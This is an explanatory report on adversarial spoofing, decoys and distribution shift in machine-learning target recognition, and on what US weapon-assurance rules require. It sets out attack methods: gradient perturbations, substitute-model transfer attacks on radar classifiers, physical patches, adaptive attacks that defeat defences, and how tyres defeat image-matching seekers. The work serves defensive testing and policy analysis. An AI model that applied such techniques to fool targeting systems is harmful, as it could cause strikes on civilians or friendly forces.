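# Adversarial Spoofing and Perception Failure in Machine-Learning Targeting: What US Weapon Assurance Does Not Require

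## How machine-learning target recognition works and how it goes wrong

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes such as tank, truck or ship. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) credits Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs with US government funding, with proposing the first system for radar images in 1993. Early systems relied on features designed by experts, such as a vehicle's outline or the pattern of its strongest radar reflections. Since the 2010s, most research has shifted to neural networks, which learn their features from labelled examples.

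Two US regimes examine weapons that use such software before troops receive them. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is a standard practice for finding hazards in a military system, rating the severity and likelihood of the resulting accidents, and reducing the risk until a responsible official accepts what remains. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a standards catalogue entry, lists a revision of 27 September 2023 as the current version.

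The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets policy for weapons that carry out some or all steps of an attack without an operator. It requires realistic testing of all these weapons. Autonomous weapons that are not exempt also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding.

Both documents use the department's older name. Since September 2025 it has also used "Department of War", a secondary title President Trump authorised by executive order, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025).

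### From the sensor to the decision to fire

Suppose a drone films the edge of a wood, where a tank stands half under the trees and a farm lorry passes on the road. The camera records each frame as a grid of pixels, with three brightness values per pixel. Detection software often works on frames of 640 by 640 pixels. From altitude, the tank might cover an area of only 20 by 10 pixels, about one two-thousandth of the frame.

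Radar data need more processing before they form an image. *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (Goodwin, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along an aircraft's flight path to imitate one very large antenna. The aircraft sends pulses towards the target and records the returning signal at a series of frequencies from each point on its path. An algorithm called back-projection converts that record into a two-dimensional image. The software then takes the logarithm of each pixel's magnitude and rescales the values so that most fall between −1 and 1. The result looks little like a photograph because it shows how strongly surfaces reflect microwaves, and a grainy pattern called speckle covers it.

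The next stage is detection, which the 1993 radar design split into two steps. A fast pass over the whole scene discarded obvious background, then a slower check separated real targets from natural clutter that resembled them. Zhou and colleagues call both steps detection and reserve "classification" for naming what is left. Many camera systems detect and classify in one pass. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* that YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of detectors, runs the full image through a single network that returns boxes and class probabilities. For the drone's frame, the output might be a box around the tank marked "tank, 0.84" and another around the lorry marked "truck, 0.91".

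Designers choose how finely a system divides objects into classes. Some radar systems aim to tell a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330. Liezenga and colleagues merged battle tanks, vans and family cars into one class, "vehicle", and they note that a human operator would then have to judge the threat. Such a detector does not distinguish lorries from tanks, so it cannot mistake one for the other.

A single frame is rarely enough to aim a weapon, so tracking software links the boxes in successive frames into one moving object, predicts where the object will be next and often pools its class scores. Pooling reduces the effect of a brief error, such as one caused by a branch hiding the turret for half a second. It helps much less when the cause moves with the object, as a painted pattern or an inflatable hull does, because the scores are then wrong in the same direction in every frame.

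The decision to engage comes last. Under the Department of Defense's directive, the software of a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to an operator, time the shot and guide the munition, provided that an operator selects the individual targets or the specific group. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. In the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon sent out to hit any T-72 it finds is therefore selecting its own targets, and a wrong class score can lead directly to a strike. Where an operator selects the target, that person can look at the image and may recognise that the software has mistaken a lorry for a tank.

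### What a class score is

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant b, applies a simple non-linear function σ, and passes the result, σ(W·x + b), to the next layer. In the radar system of Goodwin and colleagues, a group of layers called the feature extractor reduces the image to a shorter list of numbers. A second group, the classifier, turns that list into an "estimated class probability vector" with one entry for each target class.

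The last step is usually a function called softmax, which converts the network's raw outputs z₁, z₂ and so on into scores. Class i receives the score exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), so the scores are all positive and add up to one. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which for one labelled image is the negative logarithm of the correct class's score.

The scores have the form of probabilities, but they are calibrated only if, for example, objects that score 0.84 for tank turn out to be tanks 84 times in 100. Only a comparison with known cases can establish this, because the scores can change without the network becoming any more accurate. Raw outputs of 4, 2 and 1 for tank, truck and car give scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Doubling all the raw outputs raises the tank's score to 0.98. The ranking of the classes stays the same for every image, so the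 network makes the same mistakes with more apparent confidence. Training can have a similar effect, because once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, larger raw outputs continue to reduce the cross-entropy.

A high softmax score can also be misleading because softmax makes the scores for the listed classes add up to one. An object outside those classes, such as a hay baler, still receives scores, and one of them may be high. Many detectors can dismiss a region as background, but they use another learned score to do so.

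The proportion of real targets in the scene also affects how often the software is right when it declares a target. If 10 of 1,000 candidate regions contain a tank, software that finds 9 of the tanks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100 of the other regions will produce about 10 false alarms, so slightly fewer than half of its declarations will be correct. Over a crowded tank park, nearly all of the same software's declarations would be correct.

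### Three failures with different causes

Write f for the trained model, x for an image and y for the true class of the object in it.

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model misreads it, often by a change that a person would overlook or dismiss. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, give the condition as

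f(x + δ) ≠ y, subject to D(x + δ, x) < ε,

where δ is the alteration, D measures the distance between the two images and ε is the largest change allowed. Goodwin and colleagues add that the model must have classified the original image correctly, which leaves out cases where it would have erred anyway.

The model is vulnerable because training draws boundaries between classes, and a small change to an image near a boundary can move it into the wrong class. An attacker with access to the model can compute which change raises the loss fastest. Goodwin and colleagues argue that pursuing accuracy makes the model more vulnerable, because a boundary intricate enough to classify the last difficult images correctly runs very close to those images.

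The formula does not specify how an enemy would deliver δ. Few enemies can edit the pixels inside a drone's camera, so the change has to be physical, such as paint on a hull or an altered radar echo, and still work after the sensor records it. Peng and colleagues note that a real attacker generally lacks both the model and the measured data it was trained on. How well attacks work under these limits has to be tested by experiment.

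A decoy is a real object built or arranged to give a sensor the signature of a target. If s(o) is the sensor's reading of an object o, then a decoy d for a target t satisfies

s(d) ≈ s(t), although d is not a target.

A model that labels a wooden decoy "tank" may be working as well as any model could, because the label is reasonable given what reached the sensor. A decoy produces an image close to that of something else, whereas an adversarial example remains close to the image of the thing it really is. A thermal camera may expose a wooden tank that passed as real in daylight, because it supplies information that the first sensor never had. Against adversarial examples, developers can instead retrain the model on altered inputs, and Goodwin and colleagues report earlier work in which this raised robustness.

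Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it meets in use:

P_use(x, y) ≠ P_train(x, y).

Test accuracy is an estimate for the test conditions, and it carries over to the battlefield only as far as conditions there match. Snow or a new camera can create a mismatch without any enemy action. In radar images, even a small change in viewing angle may alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy on MSTAR, a US collection of vehicle images from the 1990s, is close to the maximum when training and test conditions match, but that models often do worse when the angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor setting changes. Their list of such changes includes camouflage, so an enemy can also cause a mismatch, even without knowing that a neural network is in use.

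Liezenga and colleagues took detectors that other developers had trained on civilian images and tested them on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. No public model could have been trained on this footage. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3 per cent. Average precision combines the share of a detector's boxes that are correct with the share of objects it finds. In this test, a box counted as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box was at least half of their combined area. On small objects filmed from the air, no model exceeded 10 per cent on a stricter version of the measure.

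Further training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised the score of one version of the RT-DETR detector from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent on footage from the air but lowered it from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent on footage from the ground.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the shift, because the team did not train a model on military images for comparison. Part of the low score may come from small and half-hidden objects that would be hard for any detector to find. The scoring also penalised boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, an omission that might matter little to a soldier who only needs to know that a tank is there.

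### Two errors and what they cost

Whatever the cause, an error is either a false alarm, in which the software declares a target where there is none, or a miss, in which it fails to detect a real one. Radar researchers have long evaluated their systems by the probability of each. Both probabilities depend on the score threshold for declaring a target. Lowering the threshold lets the drone find more tanks, but it also labels more lorries as tanks.

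A weapon that acts on a false alarm may strike a bus, an ambulance or friendly troops, which is both a safety and a legal problem. The Department of Defense's directive calls this unintended engagement, meaning any use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The term also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit. A weapon that overlooks a tank or fires its missile at a plywood copy is less effective, because the enemy still has the tank and, in the case of the copy, the attacker has used up a missile.

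The distinction is not always clear. A missile wasted on a decoy beside a farmhouse can also kill civilians. If a gun defending a base misses an incoming drone, the people it protects may die. Read literally, the definition of unintended engagement might cover a strike on the plywood tank, since nobody intended to hit a decoy. The same cause can also lead to either error, since a painted pattern can hide a tank or make a bus look like one.

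A single accuracy figure does not show which kinds of error a system makes. Two systems may each be right 95 per cent of the time, but one may overlook tanks while the other fires on buses. The directive distinguishes these two outcomes. It defines failure broadly and names spoofing (feeding a sensor or model false signals), decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. Minimising failure, however, means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, and the text rules out "never engaging targets" as a solution.

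### Safety, security and assurance evidence

Safety means protection from accidents, and security means protection from attacks. The Department of Defense's standard defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event that unintentionally causes such harm. Directive 3000.09 does not define security, but it calls for cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms, which mainly guard against people who gain access to the hardware, software, or network.

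A deceptive pattern on a vehicle does not fit neatly into either category. The enemy uses it deliberately but does not break into any system. The camera works, the code is intact, and the software processes the incoming light as its developers intended. If the weapon then kills the passengers of a bus, the deaths are both an accident by the weapon's owners and the result of an enemy attack.

Assurance evidence is the test results, analyses and records that justify confidence in how a system will behave under stated conditions. MIL-STD-882E has a similar concept, level of rigor, which is the depth and breadth of analysis and verification that give "a sufficient level of confidence" in a safety-related software function. Directive 3000.09 calls for sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures.

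Such evidence supports claims only about the conditions tested. A score of 95 per cent on summer images from one camera supports a claim about that camera in summer. To extend the claim to winter, the developer needs winter images. To claim that the system resists deception, the developer needs a record of someone trying to deceive it, including what that person knew about the model and what means they had.

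## Adversarial examples against target recognition

### Why small changes can flip a classifier

A tank still looks like a tank when each pixel in its picture becomes 1 per cent brighter or darker, but a change of that size can be enough to make a classifier name something else. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple addition. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a score w·x. If an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the score moves by w·δ. Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. The score then moves furthest if every pixel with a positive weight rises by ε and every pixel with a negative weight falls by ε. For n pixels whose weights have an average magnitude of m, the total movement is

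ε × m × n.

If 10,000 pixels each change by 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the weights have an average magnitude of 0.05, the raw output moves by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. In the earlier softmax example, raw outputs of 4, 2 and 1 for tank, truck and car gave the tank a score of 0.84. Subtracting 5 from the tank's raw output lowers its score to 0.04, and the truck then has the highest score, 0.71.

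The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the movement grows with the number of pixels, provided every small change pushes the same way. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and with equal weights the typical movement would be about 0.05, a hundredth as much. Peng and colleagues found the same contrast in radar experiments. Random noise made eleven recognition networks err on less than 0.2 per cent of images, while changes computed on a substitute model fooled them between a quarter and a half of the time.

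Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough for the attack to work, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. The attacker can use the slope of the loss at each pixel in place of the weight, and one pass through the network gives all the slopes. The team tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent got 99 per cent wrong after the attack. A neural network misread 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, a large amount that the team defended because people could still read the digits easily.

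Later work has weakened the claim that networks behave linearly, but it does not affect the arithmetic. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports an exact calculation of how a network's output changes along the line from an image to its adversarial version. If the linear account were literally true, both would lie in one region where the network behaves linearly. They did not, and the output changed slope more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. However, a function made of many short straight pieces can still climb steeply overall, so this result does not explain why attacks based on the slope work so well.

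*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists several rival explanations and notes that even linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. One explanation is that networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that help to separate the classes but that a small change can erase or imitate. A classifier can learn the classes from adversarial examples alone, which is rather persuasive evidence for this explanation. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a condition for linear classifiers that does not depend on which explanation is right. Adversarial examples exist when an image lies further from the true boundary between two classes than from the model's boundary. For example, an image of a tank may be far from resembling a truck but still lie just inside the region that the model labels "tank".

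### Average loss and worst loss

Developers usually judge a model by its ordinary risk, the average loss over the data:

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)].

Here L is the loss on one image and E is the average over images and their labels. Adversarial risk first finds the worst loss that an allowed change can cause on each image, and averages those:

R_adv(f) = E[max L(f(x + δ), y)], with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε.

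If L is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, ordinary risk is the error rate, and one minus the adversarial risk is robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under the worst attack that a stated threat model allows. The threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, access and resources. Changing ε changes the threat model, and so does allowing a large change to a few pixels instead of a small change to all of them.

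Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the worst case exactly for a linear classifier with two classes. Call an image's margin the distance of its score from the decision threshold, counted as positive when the label is correct. The ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). An attacker can reduce the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes, so the worst loss is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)).

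In the example with 10,000 pixels, ε‖w‖₁ is 5. Suppose one image has a margin of 3 and another has a margin of 8. The classifier gets both right, with ordinary losses of 0.05 and 0.0003. Under attack, the first image's margin falls to −2, so the classifier gets it wrong and the loss rises to 2.1. The second image's margin falls from 8 to 3, so the classifier still gets it right. On a test set of images like the first, a classifier could have perfect ordinary accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

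No such formula is known for deep networks, and finding the true maximum is usually infeasible, so testers run the best attack they have and count the errors. The measured accuracy is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack could find more errors.

### What attacks did to radar recognition

In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker full access to the model. They trained eight networks on the MSTAR radar images, which show ten types of vehicle, and set aside a quarter of the images for testing. The networks classified between 96 and nearly 100 per cent of the test images correctly. The split was random, which probably put very similar views of the same vehicle in both sets, so these figures may overstate the networks' accuracy before the attack.

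This attack bends the image slightly, whereas most add a faint pattern to it. It sets tight limits on bending in the centre, where the vehicle is, and looser limits on the ground around it. The team chose this design because a method that highlights the most influential parts of an image had shown that the networks relied more on the background than on the vehicle. Bending made the networks misclassify an average of 78.62 per cent of the images that they had classified correctly. Given their accuracy on unaltered images, that leaves an average accuracy of about 21 per cent, and between 14 and 29 per cent for the individual networks. The one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues had published twelve years earlier succeeded 69.75 per cent of the time on the same networks. The newer attack's larger advantage is that its images look more like the originals by two of three standard measures.

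An enemy without access to the target model must develop the attack on a substitute. Peng and colleagues studied this case in 2024 with SAMPLE, a US Air Force Research Laboratory collection that pairs each of 1,345 measured radar images with a simulated one. They trained eleven target networks on the measured images. To represent an attacker who had only the simulated images, they trained a substitute network on those. They used it to compute changes to the simulated images, then added the changes to the matching measured images.

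Adversarial examples made with a substitute network trained on the measured data fooled the other networks 51.87 per cent of the time. When the substitute was trained on simulated data instead, the rate fell to 24.97 per cent. The team then retrained and adjusted this substitute so that its slopes stayed stable when noise was added to the simulated images, which raised the rate to 47.36 per cent. Before these adjustments, the substitute classified only 66 per cent of the measured images correctly.

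| Experiment | Images | What the attacker had | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, linear classifier | Handwritten 3s and 7s | The model | 98% | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, average of eight networks | MSTAR radar | The model | 98% | 21% |
| Peng and colleagues, substitute trained on measured data | SAMPLE radar | The training images | About 100% | 48% |
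| Peng and colleagues, plain substitute | SAMPLE radar | Simulated images | About 100% | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues, adjusted substitute | SAMPLE radar | Simulated images | About 100% | 53% |

The rows differ in dataset and in the size of the allowed change, so only the three from Peng and colleagues can be compared directly. Their starting accuracy of about 100 per cent was measured on images used to train the target networks, because the team had too few images to set any aside for testing.

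The simulated-data attack assumes less than the others, but still a good deal. The attacker must know the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing angle, which Peng and colleagues think an enemy could work out from intelligence and intercepted signals. The enemy would know its own vehicles well enough to simulate them.

### From image files to real vehicles

All of these radar attacks altered image files, which an enemy can seldom reach. The main objection to such research is that a pattern in the physical world rarely works at a distance, from changing angles, in bad weather or against an unknown model. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, runs a programme called SABER to attack military AI systems under realistic conditions. In *SABER*, DARPA concedes that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational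 settings". According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings.

Physically carrying out such an attack on radar is very hard, because an enemy would have to reproduce the altered image by changing the echoes that reach the antenna. Zhang and colleagues write that doing this with their bending attack "remains challenging" and suggest deceptive jamming, which sends false echoes to the radar, as a possible route. Peng and colleagues cite earlier designs that move or add reflecting points on a vehicle, and one that adapts existing jamming tools. These designs are more physically realistic than changes to arbitrary pixels, but they are still some way from a demonstration that a vehicle can fool an airborne radar.

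Cameras are easier to attack because a printed patch changes the light directly. DARPA (2019) describes a widely cited case in which alterations to a stop sign led a self-driving car's software to read it as a 45 mph speed limit. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested an attack closer to military use. They found that patches placed on or near cars significantly weakened a detector working on overhead images. They named lighting, weather, season and distance as the main obstacles to fooling a detector that uses satellite images.

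The linear arithmetic gives a rough idea of how distance affects a patch. Suppose the tank from the earlier drone example covers 20 by 10 pixels and a patch covers a quarter of it. The patch then controls 50 pixels, or 150 brightness values in a colour image. With weights averaging 0.05, changing each value by 0.01 would move the score by less than 0.1. But a patch can make much larger changes. Changing each value by 0.5 would move the score by 3.75, nearly as much as the faint change to 10,000 pixels. When the drone is twice as far away, the patch covers a quarter as many pixels and the movement falls to about 0.9. A real network's weights would not stay the same, but a patch still relies on strong contrast over a small area, which shrinks quickly in the image with distance, and a person close enough to see the vehicle would also see the patch.

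The objection is weaker where it relies on the attacker not knowing the model. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, the attack succeeded about half as often without access to the measured data, and a better substitute recovered most of the loss. A developer who adapts a public detector also helps the attacker, since anyone can download the original and practise on it.

Combining sensors may help the defender more than secrecy does. A pattern that works in visible light may have no effect on a thermal camera or a laser scanner. In the presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), criticises most academic work for ignoring both physically feasible attacks and the rest of the system around the model. Other sensors and tracking software may correct a model's error, but an enemy can also attack the sensors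 or the data links. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian listed the environment, the sensors and the communication feeds as weak points that a narrow focus on the model misses.

There is still little field evidence. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) describes exercises in South Australia in late 2023, where Australian scientists simulated electronic, electro-optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic vehicles. It gives no results, and the vehicles' task was to operate under attack, not to recognise targets.

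The objection therefore accurately describes the published record. It does not establish that the danger is small, because few people have run the tests that could show whether it is. DARPA itself concludes that the operational security risks of military AI "remain largely unknown".

How often an attack must succeed to matter also depends on whom it affects. A pattern that works on one approach in twenty would be too unreliable for a tank crew to depend on, but the same rate would be alarming to the owner of a weapon if the pattern made it mistake a bus for a tank.

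### Training on attacks, and proofs with a small reach

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model as it learns and train it on both the altered and the clean images. This reduces an estimate of the adversarial risk alongside the ordinary risk. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked digits equal weight, and regenerated the attacks throughout training so that they always targeted the current version of the network. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Errors on clean digits also fell slightly, which helps explain the method's early appeal. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same size achieved almost nothing, with error rates under attack of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent.

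When the hardened network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent. An operator who relied on confidence scores to catch deceptions would have had little warning.

The improvement also depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues applied adversarial training to a radar network called ResNet, using projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeats the one-step method in smaller steps. That attack's success rate fell from 79.13 to 48.33 per cent. The bending attack makes a different kind of change from the faint added patterns used in training, and its success rate fell less, from 81.73 to 62.95 per cent.

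Certified robustness is a stronger goal, a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a certain size can alter the model's answer on a given image. For example, if the magnitudes of the linear classifier's weights sum to 500, its answer on an image with a margin of 3 cannot change as long as every pixel changes by less than 3/500, or 0.006.

Deep networks need a more indirect method, and randomised smoothing is one of the best known. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class. If p is above one half, the answer cannot change as long as the total alteration, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, stays below

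r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The reasoning is that a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so most of the votes must stay where they were. In practice the software estimates p from a sample, and the guarantee comes with a small stated chance of being wrong.

With σ at 0.25 and 99 per cent of copies in agreement, r is about 0.58. Spread evenly over a radar image of 64 by 64 pixels, that allows a change of 0.009 per pixel, roughly two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Peng and colleagues allowed 16 steps per pixel, a total of about 4.0, which is seven times the guaranteed radius. The guarantee protects even less against a patch, because turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.0, which already exceeds the radius. More noise widens the radius but hides the vehicle,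 which lowers accuracy on clean images.

Smoothing gives no guarantee against changes larger than the certified radius. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on ResNet, the bending attack's success rate fell from 81.73 to 79.65 per cent, and three of the eight rival attacks did slightly better than they had against the undefended network. These results don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover changes of that size. A certificate is valuable to a weapon's developer only if the radius covers the changes an enemy would make, and paint on a hull will usually exceed it.

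### Defences that failed once the attacker knew of them

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. Many attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient vanish or vary randomly. This is a common way for a defence to look stronger than it is, because the images that fool the model still exist, as close to the originals as before. Adaptive attacks are important because an attacker who knows how the defence works can estimate the gradient another way.

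Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks tailored to those seven defeated six completely and one in part. The developers had tested their defences with attacks that the defences happened to disable.

Zhang and colleagues report a milder example. Saving a radar image as a compressed JPEG file discards fine detail, including the computed patterns that some attacks add. This cut the success rate of projected gradient descent on ResNet from 79.13 to 46.24 per cent, and that of another recent attack from 78.08 to 39.99. The bending attack, which was not designed to defeat compression, still succeeded 78.60 per cent of the time, only three points below its rate without compression, presumably because compression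 preserves a bent outline better than a faint pattern. A tester who tried only the first two attacks might wrongly conclude that compression removes almost half the problem.

The record behind a robustness figure therefore needs to show whether the attackers knew the defence and had time to adapt their attacks to it. Later sections cover which Pentagon rules, if any, require a programme to test against such attackers.

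### GARD and SABER

DARPA announced its first large programme on the subject, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in February 2019. It objected that existing defences addressed only specific attacks defined in advance. DARPA's *GARD* describes attacks that needed less and less knowledge of their target while growing stronger against countermeasures. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, summarises the programme's aims as developing a theoretical basis for finding a system's vulnerabilities and describing the properties that make a system robust.

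GARD's best-known products are tools, including Armory, a testbed in which researchers can run repeatable attacks against their defences and alter the scenarios (DARPA, 2021). Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and that GARD's teams extended. The programme also produced APRICOT, a public dataset of real-world adversarial patches (Executive Gov, 2021). In March 2024, DARPA passed defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). These tools make weak testing easier to avoid, but someone still has to use them on a particular weapon to establish whether it resists deception.

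SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) moves the work outdoors. It aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. The team may combine physical objects, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the combined attack affects the AI. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) answers two parts of the objection about realism. The team will receive varying amounts of information about each system, so that the effect of secrecy can be measured, and it must consider several sensors at once.

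Bastian's plan has two exercises of nine months, each with four experiments. One pits the team against a self-driving ground vehicle and measures how far the attacks reduce its average speed. The other uses a drone on reconnaissance and strike missions and measures how often the missions fail. The plan scores the red team by

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, both scaled to a common range, and the weights θ sum to one. If an attack slows a vehicle from 10 to 6 metres per second, P is 0.6. The score rises when attacks do more damage, take less time or cost less. The goal is a score 40 per cent above the starting level by the last experiment of each exercise, which would mean cutting the weighted sum from, say, 0.7 to 0.5. However, the score could rise because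 attacks became cheaper, even if they did no more harm, so anyone judging the systems themselves would need P on its own.

The programme has moved from planning to awarding contracts. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), a procurement record, shows an award to Lockheed Martin worth up to $4.7 million that runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in the same month. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract on 4 May. The company says it leads the development of physical attack techniques and will take part in field tests.

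The planned timetable begins with four months of preparation. If it started in February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise would follow until about November 2027. The ground vehicle's task is to cross terrain, so its results will bear only indirectly on target recognition. The drone's strike missions are more relevant, although a mission can fail because the drone gets lost as well as because it misreads a target.

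## Decoys and disguises in war and in trials

DARPA's exercises have not yet produced results, so most evidence about deception outside the laboratory comes from war reporting and one often-retold trial. This evidence is patchier than that from the radar experiments because officials speak anonymously, both sides have reasons to exaggerate, and few reporters describe what software, if any, examined the target.

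### Wooden launchers and roadside mannequins

In the summer of 2022 Ukraine had 16 HIMARS, American truck-mounted rocket launchers that Russia badly wanted to destroy. Ukrainian troops put wooden copies in the field. The War Zone's *Ukraine Situation Report*, which relays a Washington Post story, describes how Russian drones and satellites passed the positions of supposed launchers to warships in the Black Sea. The copies drew at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks, according to one anonymous Ukrainian official cited in The Kyiv Independent's *Washington Post* (2022). The story contains no sign of machine learning, and people watching drone video probably picked the targets.

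Russian missile strikes on decoy launchers do not prove that the Russians believed the launchers were real. A commander who thinks a launcher has a one in four chance of being real will still fire if he is willing to use more than four missiles to destroy a real one. The War Zone makes the same point less formally, saying that HIMARS were too valuable a target to pass up.

In January 2026 a Russian drone unit called Rubicon hit a mock-up of an F-16 fighter at an airfield some 200 kilometres behind the front. The drone's video showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape, and Rubicon admitted that the target was a mock-up, according to the Croatian newspaper Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje*. Russian troops also use decoys, leaving dummy launchers in plain view near well-hidden real ones, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead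 Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, published in December 2026. In both cases, the decoys reportedly fooled human drone operators.

Reports of decoys being used against AI-guided drones are recent and contain little evidence. In November 2026 Russian troops began placing uniformed mannequins with mock machine guns on pickup trucks beside roads in occupied Ukraine. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* links them to the Hornet-2, an American drone that Russian military bloggers credit with finding targets by itself, but adds that no reliable data exist on whether the mannequins work. Focus' *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг*, a Ukrainian report, describes their anti-AI purpose as an assumption by analysts. That assumption calls for caution, because UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* described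 Russian mannequins in October 2024, and the experts it cited thought they were meant to confuse human pilots.

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) proposes that decoys can fool automated classifiers but says he has not observed it. He served in a command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, so he would profit from a stronger claim. He may not have observed the effect partly because few drones were choosing targets alone. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target.

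### Tyres on bombers

On 28 August 2023 a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 airbase with car tyres laid across its wings and fuselage. In *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, Cotovio and Mezzofiore reported for CNN that they could not verify why the tyres were there. According to Ukrinform's *Russia covering aircraft with car tires will unlikely protect them from drones*, a NATO official told them that the tyres were probably meant to protect against drones, but that he did not know whether they would have any effect.

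The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* offered a more specific explanation, that the tyres break up the aircraft's infrared image and so confuse cruise missiles that steer by image matching. Such a missile carries stored pictures of its targets and compares them with what its camera sees. In a simple version, each pixel counts as +1 if it is brighter than average and −1 if it is darker, and the match score is

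(agreeing pixels − disagreeing pixels) / all pixels.

An untouched bomber scores 1. If tyres reverse the brightness of 30 per cent of its pixels, the score falls to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a seeker that requires a score of at least 0.6 will not identify the aircraft as a target. This calculation doesn't depend on learning from data, so the tyres might defeat a missile that contains no machine learning.

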